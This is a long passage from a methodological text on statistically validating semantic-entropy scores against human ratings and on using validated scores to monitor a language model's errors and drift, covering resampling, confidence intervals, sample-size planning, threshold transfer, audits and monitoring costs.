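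Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to reduce this noise. Miller shows that it can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which resampling can't remove. In a study of entropy, it would also change the behaviour being measured.

### Resampling whole prompts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the validation set as a stand-in for the population and drawing new sets from it. When the prompts are otherwise unrelated, the procedure is as follows.

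1. Keep each prompt together with its responses, entropy score and human ratings.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement until the new set has as many prompts as the original. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the whole statistic, such as Spearman's correlation or the AUROC, on the new set.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

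Drawing individual responses or pairs instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. If the researchers sampled a fixed number of prompts from each entropy band, they should also redraw within each band and keep the weights.

Redrawing the ten responses within each prompt as well, to allow for noise in the entropy score, makes the entropies too low. The redrawn responses contain repeats, so ten different answers become about 6.5 on average. Sampling fresh responses from the model is a better way to measure that noise.

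### Prompts that share a source

Prompts are often related too. A researcher may write five versions of one scenario or take several claims from one text. In the real test results in Miller's paper, accounting for questions that shared a passage multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on one reading test, DROP, and by 1.10 on another, RACE-H. Because the effect varies this much, researchers have to measure it for each set of prompts.

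In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how much this matters using GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by changing the details in templates. Each test used 100 problems, but the number of templates varied. The table shows the spread of one small model's score over 1,000 random draws and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the true score.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation (points) | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, whole templates resampled |
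|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the usual interval missed the true score about half the time. Its average width was almost the same in every row, so a reader could not have told from the interval that it was unreliable. Resampling whole templates raised coverage a lot, but coverage was still too low with only ten. In a second test, on programming tasks, resampling whole code repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories and 0% with one, since a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

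Qiu corrects for this by estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot or results from earlier systems, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten problems each and a ρ of 0.74, the multiplier is 2.8. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy on the maths problems, but coverage was as low as 76% for the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Spearman's correlation and AUROC aren't simple averages either, so the widened interval is only a rough guide for them.

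### Intervals for a correlation, a kappa and an AUROC

For Spearman's correlation, a common approximation first transforms ρ to z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms the limits back. With n independent prompts, the standard error of z is approximately

√((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)).

A correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.76 with 50 prompts and 0.49 to 0.69 with 200. The interval with 50 prompts is too wide to tell a weak relationship from a strong one.

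For kappa, the simplest approximation treats the chance agreement p_e as known and uses

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement. If both labels are equally common, p_e is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.56 corresponds to agreement on 78% of items. With 50 independent items, the interval runs from 0.33 to 0.79.

Tan and colleagues found this kappa between semantic entropy and their raters' majority choices, using 50 problems with three comparisons each. Their tables include no interval. It would run from 0.43 to 0.69 if all 150 comparisons were independent, but they weren't, because the three comparisons for each problem involve the same three sets of solutions. If the second and third comparisons for each problem added no information, the interval for 50 items would apply.

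For an AUROC of A, based on w wrong and r right answers, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (wr),

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). An AUROC of 0.79 from 45 wrong and 105 right answers has a standard error of 0.044, so the interval is about 0.09 either way, or 0.70 to 0.88. Doubling the number of right answers would only narrow this margin from 0.086 to 0.082. Doubling the number of wrong answers would narrow it to 0.065.

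Farquhar and colleagues' biography test had 45 wrong and 105 right claims, but they came from only 21 biographies, about seven claims each. If the claims in one biography had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 1.6 and the margin for an AUROC of 0.79 would grow to roughly 0.11. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin would be about 0.14. Nobody has published the actual correlation, so these figures are only illustrations.

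### Rare behaviour

When the behaviour of interest is rare, the number of positive cases limits what a study can establish. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts produce a false medical claim, and a threshold on entropy catches 18 of them. The estimated catch rate is 90%, but its precision depends only on the 20 positives, not on the other 980 prompts.

The Wilson interval suits proportions from small samples. For an observed share p̂ of n cases and z = 1.96, it is

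[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 18 of 20, this gives an interval of 70% to 97%. The researchers have to estimate the false alarm rate separately. If they check 30 negatives and find three false alarms, the interval for that rate is 3% to 26%. A detector with these results might be very good or nearly useless, depending on where the true rates fall within the two intervals.

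A perfect result leaves some doubt as well. If a detector misses none of 20 positives, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 14%.

A two-sided exact interval has an upper limit of 17%, because it leaves only 2.5% in that tail. A report should state which bound it uses. With no misses, the one-sided bound falls below 5% at 59 positives and below 1% at 299.

Researchers can search for more errors instead of relying on a random sample to include them, but the search has to use something other than entropy. If they look mainly among high-entropy prompts, they will mostly find errors that entropy already catches, and the catch rate will look too high.

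The same two counts matter in research on automated judges. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) correct the share of answers that a language model marks as right, using the rates at which it correctly identifies right and wrong answers. They estimate these rates from separate human-labelled samples. They recommend starting with a pilot of about ten examples of each kind, then giving most of the remaining labels to the kind that contributes more uncertainty.

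They report that about 200 labelled examples, split equally, are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1 in one case, where the judge correctly classifies 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones and marks 30% of all answers as right. This number is a poor rule of thumb because the corrected accuracy in that case is 0%, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. Even so, their formula appears to give about 360 examples, and it would give nearly 900 if the judge marked 50% of answers as right. The method also treats human labels as the truth, so it doesn't allow for raters who disagree.

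### The dispute over normal approximations

Miller recommends calculating standard errors from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. The 95% interval is then the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The theorem applies to any test with many questions and scores of finite variance, so he considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

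In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that such intervals are usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also did poorly on small samples. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy about as often as intended at every size.

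The normal interval fails worst near 0% and 100%, where people hope a detector's results will be. For 18 catches out of 20, it runs from 77% to 103%. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty, even though a detector with a true catch rate of 95% would catch all 20 in 36% of studies. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all catch rates as equally likely gives 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20, the same as the Wilson interval to the nearest percentage point.

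The two sides differ less on large samples. Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for thousands of questions, and Miller assumes a large number of questions. With 180 catches out of 200, the normal and Wilson limits are within a percentage point of each other. There is little reason to use the normal interval for a simple proportion, because the alternatives are just as easy to compute. If chance agreement is fixed at 0.5, applying Wilson's formula to the 39 agreements in 50 items also changes the interval for kappa, from 0.33–0.79 to 0.30–0.74.

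The evidence is less settled when questions are related. In another simulation, Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals adjusted for groups of related questions were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. But the data came from the same kind of distribution that the Bayesian model assumes, which gave that model an advantage. In further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal-approximation intervals.

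For most validation studies, treating related prompts as independent is a bigger risk than using the wrong formula. The wrong formula reduced coverage from 95% to 92.5%, but Qiu found coverage of 51% when prompts from ten templates were treated as independent.

### Comparing two scores on the same prompts

Researchers often want to know whether entropy matches human judgement better than a simpler score does. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a poor test, because both scores face the same easy and hard prompts. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two average scores on the same questions as

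√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 SE_A SE_B r),

where r is the correlation between the scores on individual questions. The same relation holds for two AUROCs if r is the correlation between their sampling errors. Suppose that two scores each have an AUROC standard error of 0.044 and that r is 0.8. The difference then has a standard error of 0.028, compared with 0.062 if the researchers had used separate sets of prompts. A difference of 0.06 would be significant in the paired comparison and well within the noise in the other.

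For Spearman's correlation or the AUROC, researchers can use the bootstrap without estimating r. They resample the prompts, calculate both statistics on the same resample, and record the difference. Repeating this gives an interval for the difference.

For yes/no judgements, only the cases where one score is right and the other wrong help show which is better. In the study by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy matched the raters on about five or six more comparisons than cosine similarity did. If it was right on six comparisons where cosine similarity was wrong, and the reverse never happened, an exact sign test gives p = 0.03. A 5–0 split gives p = 0.06, and a 13–7 split, which also has a difference of six, gives p = 0.26. The paper doesn't report the split, but the two scores are so different that each was probably right on some comparisons where the other was wrong. The study therefore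 gives little evidence that semantic entropy is better than cosine similarity.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) shows how to compare two judges with fewer labels by concentrating on the responses where they disagree. Two language models judged the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. Without seeing the verdicts, one author labelled all 252, along with a sample of 252 responses on which the models agreed. The labeller sided with one judge in about three fifths of the disagreements. Only the disagreements can show which judge is closer to the human, but the sample of agreements is needed to estimate how often each judge is right. Each response in that sample represents about 11 on which the models agreed. The main weakness is that a single person provided the reference labels.

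To rank ten ways of detecting wrong answers, McCabe and colleagues calculated a 95% interval for each AUROC by DeLong's method, simulated contests between pairs of methods by drawing plausible values from these intervals, and estimated a range of possible ranks for each method. This is better than ranking the point estimates because it takes uncertainty into account. However, if they drew the two values in each contest independently, as their description suggests, they lost the benefit of having tested every method on the same questions.

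Detecting small differences requires many prompts, even with pairing. In Miller's example, it takes about 969 independent questions to detect a difference of three percentage points with 80% probability.

### Choosing and reporting on the same prompts

If researchers try several scores and report only the best one, its measured correlation with human ratings will usually be too high. Suppose six scores each have a true correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, and a study tests them all on the same 50 prompts. If their random errors were independent, the best of the six would show a correlation of about 0.71 on average. Errors on the same prompts are usually correlated, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between errors is 0.8, the best score would average about 0.65. The same problem arises when researchers try several temperatures or grouping rules and report the best result.

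Choosing a threshold has a similar effect. If a score is unrelated to the human labels and the validation set has 20 positives and 30 negatives, the best threshold on that set will have a catch rate that is on average 15 to 20 percentage points above its false alarm rate, although the two rates would be equal on new prompts.

Researchers can make several choices in one study. Before computing entropy, Tan and colleagues compared six entailment models on 55 labelled pairs and chose the one that matched the majority label on 43 of them, three more than GPT-4o. That choice was reasonable, but the model's 78% accuracy has a Wilson interval of 66% to 87%, which doesn't account for picking the best of six. Wu and colleagues ran an automatic selection procedure 1,600 times to choose the components of their combined token score, using the same 1,000 responses on which they reported the score's performance.

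The solution is to make every choice on one set of prompts and report the result on another. When labels are scarce, cross-validation can reuse them, as long as the researchers repeat all the choices within each training portion. Every extra option still uses up labels. For example, according to *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), adding a judge to a panel may add information, but it also uses labels needed to fit and select the panel.

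The pilot and test sets must not share sources. Qiu first split the maths templates within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions behind the pilot templates also appeared in the test set at another level. Splitting by original question instead did not change the results for average accuracy, but it lowered coverage for success within 16 attempts from 80% to 76%. Part of that drop may have come from the pilot having fewer distinct questions. An entropy study should likewise keep all rewordings of a prompt in the same set.

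### Significant correlation and adequate agreement

A correlation is statistically significant if one that large would be unlikely when the true correlation is zero. That is a very low standard for a measuring instrument. With 50 prompts, any correlation above about 0.28 is significant at the 5% level, and with 200 prompts, 0.14 is enough.

In the appendix of Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy and cosine similarity had a correlation of −0.048 for one model, with a p-value of 0.04. The negative sign is expected, because more varied responses should be less similar, but entropy barely predicts similarity here. The p-value implies about 1,800 data points, although the benchmark has only 300 problems. The data points are probably steps from the same solutions, which would make the p-value too small.

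A correlation is easier to judge when converted into the share of prompt pairs that entropy and the human ratings put in the same order. If entropy and ratings follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 means they agree on about 71% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.28 means they agree on about 59%. Guessing gives 50%. Whether 71% is adequate depends on the use, and researchers should decide on a minimum before they see the data.

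Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, offers another way to judge a correlation, by how many human ratings an automated score could save. The design collects automated scores for all N items and human ratings for a random n of them, then combines the two to estimate the average human rating. To match the precision of n* human ratings without automated scores, it needs

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − R²)],

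where R² is the share of variance in the human ratings that the automated scores predict. However large N becomes, n can't fall below n*(1 − R²). A correlation of 0.60 corresponds to an R² of about 0.36, so matching 200 human ratings would still take at least 128. An R² of 0.70 would lower the minimum to 60.

Kim also points out that high agreement doesn't show that an automated score measures the same thing as human raters do. Entropy and the raters' scores might both depend on the length of the answers, for example. Agreement can also vary between topics. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects. A single figure would have hidden the aspects on which the models agreed poorly with the experts.

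### Planning the number of prompts and positives

Researchers can work out most of what they need before paying for ratings.

1. **Write down the claim and the minimum result that would support it.** For example, the lower limit of the 95% interval for Spearman's correlation should be at least 0.50. The claim should also specify the kind of prompt, the grouping rule and the sampling settings.

2. **Run a pilot.** It gives rough values for the correlation, the reliability of the ratings, the share of positives and the similarity of prompts from the same source. Qiu recommends several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With six sources, predictions of how much the spread would grow were typically wrong by anything from −38% to +20%, and with 15 the range was −11% to +16%.

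3. **Calculate the number of prompts for the correlation.** If the true correlation is 0.60, an interval with a lower limit of 0.50 takes about 220 independent prompts. Since the observed correlation will fall below 0.60 about half the time, an 80% chance of reaching that limit takes about 450. If a lower limit of 0.40 is good enough, the numbers fall to 65 and 130.

4. **Calculate the number of positives separately.** The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of them and that 5% of randomly chosen prompts are positive.

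| Positives | 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate | Random prompts needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% to 97% | 400 |
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 2,000 |
| 200 | 85% to 93% | 4,000 |

5. **Allow for shared sources.** With five prompts per source and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 220 independent prompts become about 480 prompts from 97 sources. It is usually better to find more sources than to write more versions of each prompt. At the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found, going from five to ten problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

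6. **Divide the budget between prompts, responses and raters.** If the pilot shows low reliability, extra raters or responses will raise the correlation that the study can hope to find. Otherwise, the money is better spent on prompts. If the total is still too high, the researchers can make a narrower claim, such as one about a single kind of prompt, before they collect the data.

7. **Fix the score, the threshold and the analysis, then collect the final ratings.** The results should include the interval and its method, along with the numbers of prompts, sources, raters and positives.

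## Using a validated entropy score to monitor a model

People can use an output entropy score to flag individual prompts whose responses vary a lot, so that someone reviews the answers. They can also track the average entropy over many prompts from week to week to notice when the model starts to behave differently.

Each use needs its own validation. To flag prompts, researchers need labelled answers that show how many bad ones a threshold catches and how many good ones it flags. To track a model, they need evidence that human ratings change when average entropy changes. This requires ratings of answers to the same prompts from at least two versions of the model, because ratings of a single version only compare prompts with each other.

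### From a threshold to a reviewer's workload

A reviewer's workload depends on precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually wrong. If b is the base rate (the share of all answers that are wrong), c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 1% of 100,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 wrong answers and 9,900 of the 99,000 right ones, so its precision is 900/10,800, or about 8%.

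A validation set can overstate a detector's precision if researchers searched for errors to include in it. In a set of 20 wrong and 30 right answers, a detector that flags 18 of the wrong ones and 3 of the right ones has a precision of 18/21, or 86%. With the same catch and false alarm rates, its precision would be 8% if 1% of answers were wrong.

The small set also leaves the two rates uncertain. For a base rate of 1%, the table pairs the two rates at the worst ends of their 95% Wilson intervals, at their estimates, and at the best ends.

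| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision | Wrong answers in 1,000 flags | Flags per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26% | 3% | 27 | 26,100 |
| 90% | 10% | 8% | 83 | 10,800 |
| 97% | 3% | 22% | 221 | 4,400 |

If each flag takes two minutes to review, 1,000 flags take about 33 hours. Finding each wrong answer then takes about 24 minutes by the middle estimate, 75 minutes in the worst case and nine in the best. Even the worst case is better than reading 1,000 answers at random, which would turn up about ten errors.

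The range from 3% to 22% is wider than a 95% interval for precision because its ends assume that both true rates are at the bad ends of their intervals, or both at the good ends. The two estimates come from separate groups of answers, so this is less likely than either rate being at its limit alone. An approximate 95% interval for precision is 3.3% to 21%.

The difference is small because most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. Labelling more right answers therefore reduces it most. If the researchers had found 30 false alarms among 300 right answers, the extremes would be 5% and 12%. If they had found 180 catches among 200 wrong answers, the extremes would still be 3% and 21%. Right answers are also much easier to find when errors are rare.

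### Choosing a threshold and moving it to new prompts

With few responses per prompt, many thresholds give the same result. Five responses, for example, can't produce a score between 0 and 0.50 nats, the entropy of a 4–1 split. Arana and colleagues conclude that the threshold needs no careful tuning from 0 to 0.5 nats, because every threshold in this range gave them the same result. But they drew five responses per prompt, so that result follows from arithmetic.

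The choice of threshold matters above that point. The lower threshold flagged 99 of the 520 cases and caught 61 of the 101 errors. A threshold of 0.6 flagged only about 30 cases and caught about 24 errors, so precision rose from 62% to roughly 80%, but most errors went unflagged. Errors made up 19% of these cases. If they made up 1%, the lower threshold would have a precision of only 6%, assuming the same catch and false alarm rates.

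Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested whether thresholds set on one group of questions work on another. For each of 19 scores, they used 500 questions to set thresholds meant to catch a chosen share of wrong answers. They then measured the gap between the target and actual shares on 1,000 trivia questions, averaged over all targets from 0% to 100%.

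For semantic entropy on Llama-3-8B, the average miss was 3.5 percentage points when the thresholds came from other trivia questions and 7.3 points when they came from school maths. Semantic entropy was one of the scores least affected by this change. For kernel language entropy, the graded alternative, the average miss rose from 4.7 to 17.3 points. On GPT-4o mini, the average miss for semantic entropy was smaller with thresholds from maths (4.5 points) than from trivia (6.0), so small differences in these figures may not mean much.

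This test covers only the catch rate. A threshold can keep catching 90% of errors on new prompts while its false alarm rate doubles, which would nearly double the reviewers' workload when errors are rare.

### Tracking entropy on a fixed panel

The average entropy of live traffic is hard to interpret because users' prompts change. Suppose that 80% of prompts are factual questions with an average entropy of 0.2 nats and 20% are open requests with an average of 1.5. The overall average is 0.46. If open requests grow to 40% of traffic, the average rises to 0.72 although the model hasn't changed.

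A fixed panel avoids this. The monitoring team sends the same prompts at every check, with the same sampling settings, number of responses and grouping rule. For each prompt, they subtract the earlier entropy from the later one, then average the differences. With P unrelated prompts, the standard error of this average is

SD(differences) / √P.

Subtracting each prompt's earlier score from its later one removes the variation between prompts, which is usually large. For example, suppose the true entropies of prompts have a standard deviation of 0.6 nats, and sampling noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.23 nats, about what ten responses gave in an earlier example. With two separate random sets of 200 prompts, the difference in mean score has a standard error of 0.064 nats. With the same 200 prompts both times, the standard error is 0.023 nats if the model hasn't changed, so reusing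 the prompts makes it possible to detect a shift about a third as large.

To find out how much the average moves by chance, the team can run the panel twice, on different days, before anything changes. They can also run a permutation test on the saved responses. For this, they sort each prompt's earlier and later responses into one shared set of categories. They then shuffle which responses count as earlier and recalculate the average change, repeating this several thousand times. If the real change is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. Unlike the permutation test, the repeat run also captures any day-to-day variation in the service.

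Frequent checks produce false alarms. A team that tests every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the checks are independent. Reacting only to changes of more than three standard errors lowers this to about 13%.

The team should also record each prompt's most common answer, because entropy stays the same if a 9–1 split in favour of "yes" becomes a 9–1 split in favour of "no". Even a clear fall in entropy is only a reason to collect new labels, because a model becomes more consistent whether it has learned the right answers or a misconception.

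A panel also goes out of date as people start using the model for other things. Comparing it with a fresh random sample of live prompts at each check shows how much the two differ.

### Estimating accuracy by domain from token entropy

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested a signal that takes less compute because it needs only one response per prompt. For each token in the response, they calculated an entropy from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. They summarised these values with statistics such as the average, the maximum and several quantiles, and trained a small classifier on those statistics to estimate whether the response was right. They then averaged the classifier's estimates over all prompts in a domain to estimate accuracy for that domain.

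This is token entropy, so it includes uncertainty about wording and requires no grouping. It also needs log-probabilities, which some commercial models no longer return. Unlike output entropy, it can still vary when every sampled answer agrees. On questions where all ten responses fell into one category, Liu found an AUROC of 0.60 for token entropy, whereas output entropy can't do better than 0.5.

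Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten sets of maths and science questions. A language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed with human judgement in 99% of 1,000 cases. When they trained the classifier on one easy and one hard set, its estimates of accuracy on the other eight were off by 3 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Training on two sets of medium difficulty gave errors of 9 to 19 points. Over all choices of training sets, a simpler method that applies a threshold to a single statistic had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier.

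The error in a domain's estimated accuracy was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right from wrong answers in that domain. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro explain that overestimates and underestimates for single answers cancel out in the average if the estimates are well calibrated. A score can therefore be useful for tracking a domain's accuracy but poor at flagging individual wrong answers, so each use needs its own validation.

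The results were weaker on real user conversations, where another language model judged each response on a scale from 1 to 10. For four of the nine models, the estimated scores for 11 categories of request correlated with the judge's scores at 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was statistically significant. Estimates that worked well for a model on the maths and science questions didn't always work as well here. Nobody compared the estimates for these conversations with human ratings.

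The study compares domains at one point in time and doesn't follow a model through updates. An average error of 8 points is small enough to find a domain where the model does badly, but too large to detect a 3-point drop in accuracy.

### Changes that void an earlier validation

A validation applies to one combination of model, settings, grouping rule and prompts. Some changes are easy to see in the scores, but others show up only when people label new answers.

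| Change | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The same entropy corresponds to a different risk of error | The panel average or the share of prompts at 0 jumps, but only fresh labels show the new risk |
| Sampling settings or number of responses | The level of the score changes although the model hasn't | Most panel prompts with varied answers move in the same direction |
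| Grouping model or its instructions | The same responses fall into different categories | Regrouping saved responses gives different counts |
| Language | Grouping and labelling errors become more or less common | Translations of one prompt get different scores, and native speakers disagree with the groups |
| Prompt mix | More questions have several right answers, or the topics are new | The live average moves while the panel average stays the same |

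The number of sampled responses alone can have a large effect on the entropy score. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) studies formal specifications that models wrote for 161 programming tasks. The average semantic entropy rose from 1.00 nats with five attempts per task to 1.97 with 30 and 2.20 with 50. The calculation also leaves out failed attempts, so a model that fails more often would have fewer responses counted and, other things being equal, a lower score.

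Changing the instructions that precede a user's prompt can also make an uncertainty score less reliable. Bakman and colleagues found that earlier chat messages and typing errors had little effect on most scores, but an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation made many of them worse at identifying wrong answers. A company might add such an instruction to improve its product's tone, without realising that it affects the monitoring.

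### Why a threshold may not survive post-training

Developers often train a model further, which can change how closely the agreement among its responses tracks accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using the most common answer to each question. They call a model calibrated if the share of responses giving that answer matches how often it is right. They found that base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence.

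Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how base models learn. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. Lowering the answer's probability would reduce the model's training loss, so training should already have made this correction if it was easy to learn. The correction is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. They prove part of this argument and support the rest with weaker proofs and experiments.

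Reinforcement learning has a different objective, which doesn't encourage calibration in the same way, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with it broke the calibration. Step-by-step reasoning also broke it, even in base models, presumably because the model can't predict its answer until it has done the reasoning. A threshold set on a base model or an earlier tuned version may therefore correspond to a different risk of error after an update.

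The size of the change depends on the training recipe. All ten responses fell into one category on 28.5% of questions for the tuned Qwen3-14B, but Liu found rates of 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for a Llama model trained with the Tulu-3 recipe. No single correction would suit all four models. The direction of the mismatch can also change. Cao and colleagues found that base models had too much entropy for how well they predicted human text, while the largest instruction-tuned models had too little.

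An entropy score can remain useful after a model's entropy falls. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) found that fine-tuning generally reduced entropy, by amounts that depended on the task. But after they controlled for length and other factors, the correlation between entropy per token and diversity of meaning was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models. An update that makes entropy a worse sign of error could therefore also make it a better sign of diversity.

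Future training may again change how entropy relates to errors. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training a model so that agreement among its sampled answers matches how often they are right. Entropy might predict errors better in such a model, but the old threshold would still need checking.

For example, if a model's ten sampled answers to a question split 7–2–1 before an update and 9–1 after it, the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.33 nats. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the earlier set, even if the most common answer was wrong both times. Lowering the threshold until it flags the same share of prompts as before would restore the review workload, but might not restore the precision or the share of wrong answers caught.

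### Auditing flagged and unflagged answers

Once a detector is in use, checking flagged answers gives a good estimate of its precision. If people read 100 randomly chosen flagged answers and find that eight are wrong, the 95% interval for precision is 4% to 15%. This interval is narrower than the one from 20 wrong and 30 right answers, and it doesn't require an assumed base rate.

The team also needs to label a random sample of unflagged answers, because reading flagged answers can't reveal the errors that the threshold misses, including answers that are wrong every time. In the example with 100,000 answers, 89,200 are unflagged and 100 of those are wrong, about one in 900. A sample of 300 would probably contain no errors. Finding none gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1% on the error rate among unflagged answers, or about 890 missed errors, so the catch rate could be as low as 50%.

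A small audit can therefore reveal a serious failure but can't confirm that the detector catches 90% of errors. Repeating it every month gives 3,600 labelled answers a year. If four of them are wrong, the catch rate is probably between 78% and 96%. The months can be combined only if the model, the settings and the kinds of prompt stayed the same.

After each change listed in the table, the team should rerun the panel and label new samples of flagged and unflagged answers. Until it has those labels, its precision and catch rate figures apply only to the system as it was before the change.

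### Combining a few human labels with many scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct an average calculated from many automatic scores. Let g be the probability of error that a formula predicts from an answer's entropy, and let y be 1 if people judge the answer wrong and 0 otherwise. With N scored answers and a separate random sample of n labelled ones,

estimated error rate = average of g over the N answers + average of (y − g) over the n labelled answers.

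For example, suppose the formula predicts an error rate of 6% over 20,000 answers. In a random sample of 500 more answers, it predicts 5.5%, but people find that 8% are wrong. The formula is 2.5 points too low on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate for the 20,000 is 8.5%.

The standard error is

√(Var(g)/N + Var(y − g)/n).

If the predictions explain 36% of the variance in the labels, this is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.2 for the 500 labels alone. Reaching the same precision without the scores would take about 770 labels.

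The saving is much smaller for rare errors. At a base rate of 1%, a flag that catches 90% of errors with 10% false alarms explains only about 7% of the variance in the labels, so it can reduce the number of labels needed by at most 7%. Choosing which answers to label helps more. By the large-sample formula, labeling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, then weighting the results, gives the same precision with 36% as many labels. This formula is reliable only with thousands of labels, because 250 unflagged answers would contain 0.3 errors on average.

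The method doesn't assume that entropy predicts errors well. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Several other assumptions do matter:

- The labelled answers are a random sample from the same population as the scored ones. Labelling only flagged answers, or using last year's labels for this year's traffic, breaks this assumption.
- The team fixed the prediction formula without using these labels, or used cross-validation to keep fitting and correction separate.
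- The human labels are right. If raters share a mistake, the correction passes it on to the estimate.
- The answers are independent. If many come from the same source, the standard error has to allow for that.

The result is an average for the whole population. It doesn't identify which unflagged answers are wrong.

### The cost of monitoring

Flagging requires far more computation than tracking because every prompt needs a score. At ten responses per prompt, scoring 100,000 prompts requires a million responses, while one check of a 200-prompt panel requires 2,000. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the five- to tenfold increase in computation as a major obstacle to using semantic entropy in practice.

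Spending extra effort only on unstable answers still requires sampling every case several times. Arana and colleagues used about 738,000 tokens in total when they prompted the models again only on cases where the five responses disagreed, and 952,000 when they did so for every case. If each new attempt used about the same number of tokens, the original five responses account for around 690,000 tokens in each total.

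Stopping early can reduce the number of responses sampled per prompt. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy and draws responses until the variance of the estimate is low enough. The stopping rule has to allow for answers that haven't appeared yet, or it may stop too soon when the first few responses agree. If the threshold flags any disagreement, sampling can stop at the first response that differs. This avoids few responses when most prompts get unanimous answers, because those prompts still need the full sample. Stopping early also gives prompts different sample sizes, which can bias comparisons between their scores.

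Another approach is to make each response more informative. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho lower the probability of tokens that would repeat the meaning of an earlier response. To correct for this change, they weight each response by its original probability divided by its probability under the altered sampling. This finds more distinct answers with the same number of responses, but it requires the model's token probabilities during sampling and runs an entailment model repeatedly as the model writes each response.

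A trained probe can predict whether semantic entropy is high or low without repeated sampling. Kossen and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question, labelled the question's semantic entropy as high or low, and trained a linear classifier to predict that label from the model's internal activations. This training requires no human labels. The classifier needs only one pass through the model, and one version works before the model has written any of its answer. These probes generalized to new tasks better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers, but they detected errors less well than full sampling.

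A probe needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. It also has to be retrained and checked again when the model changes, because the activations change too. It is trained to predict entropy, so it can't be expected to flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

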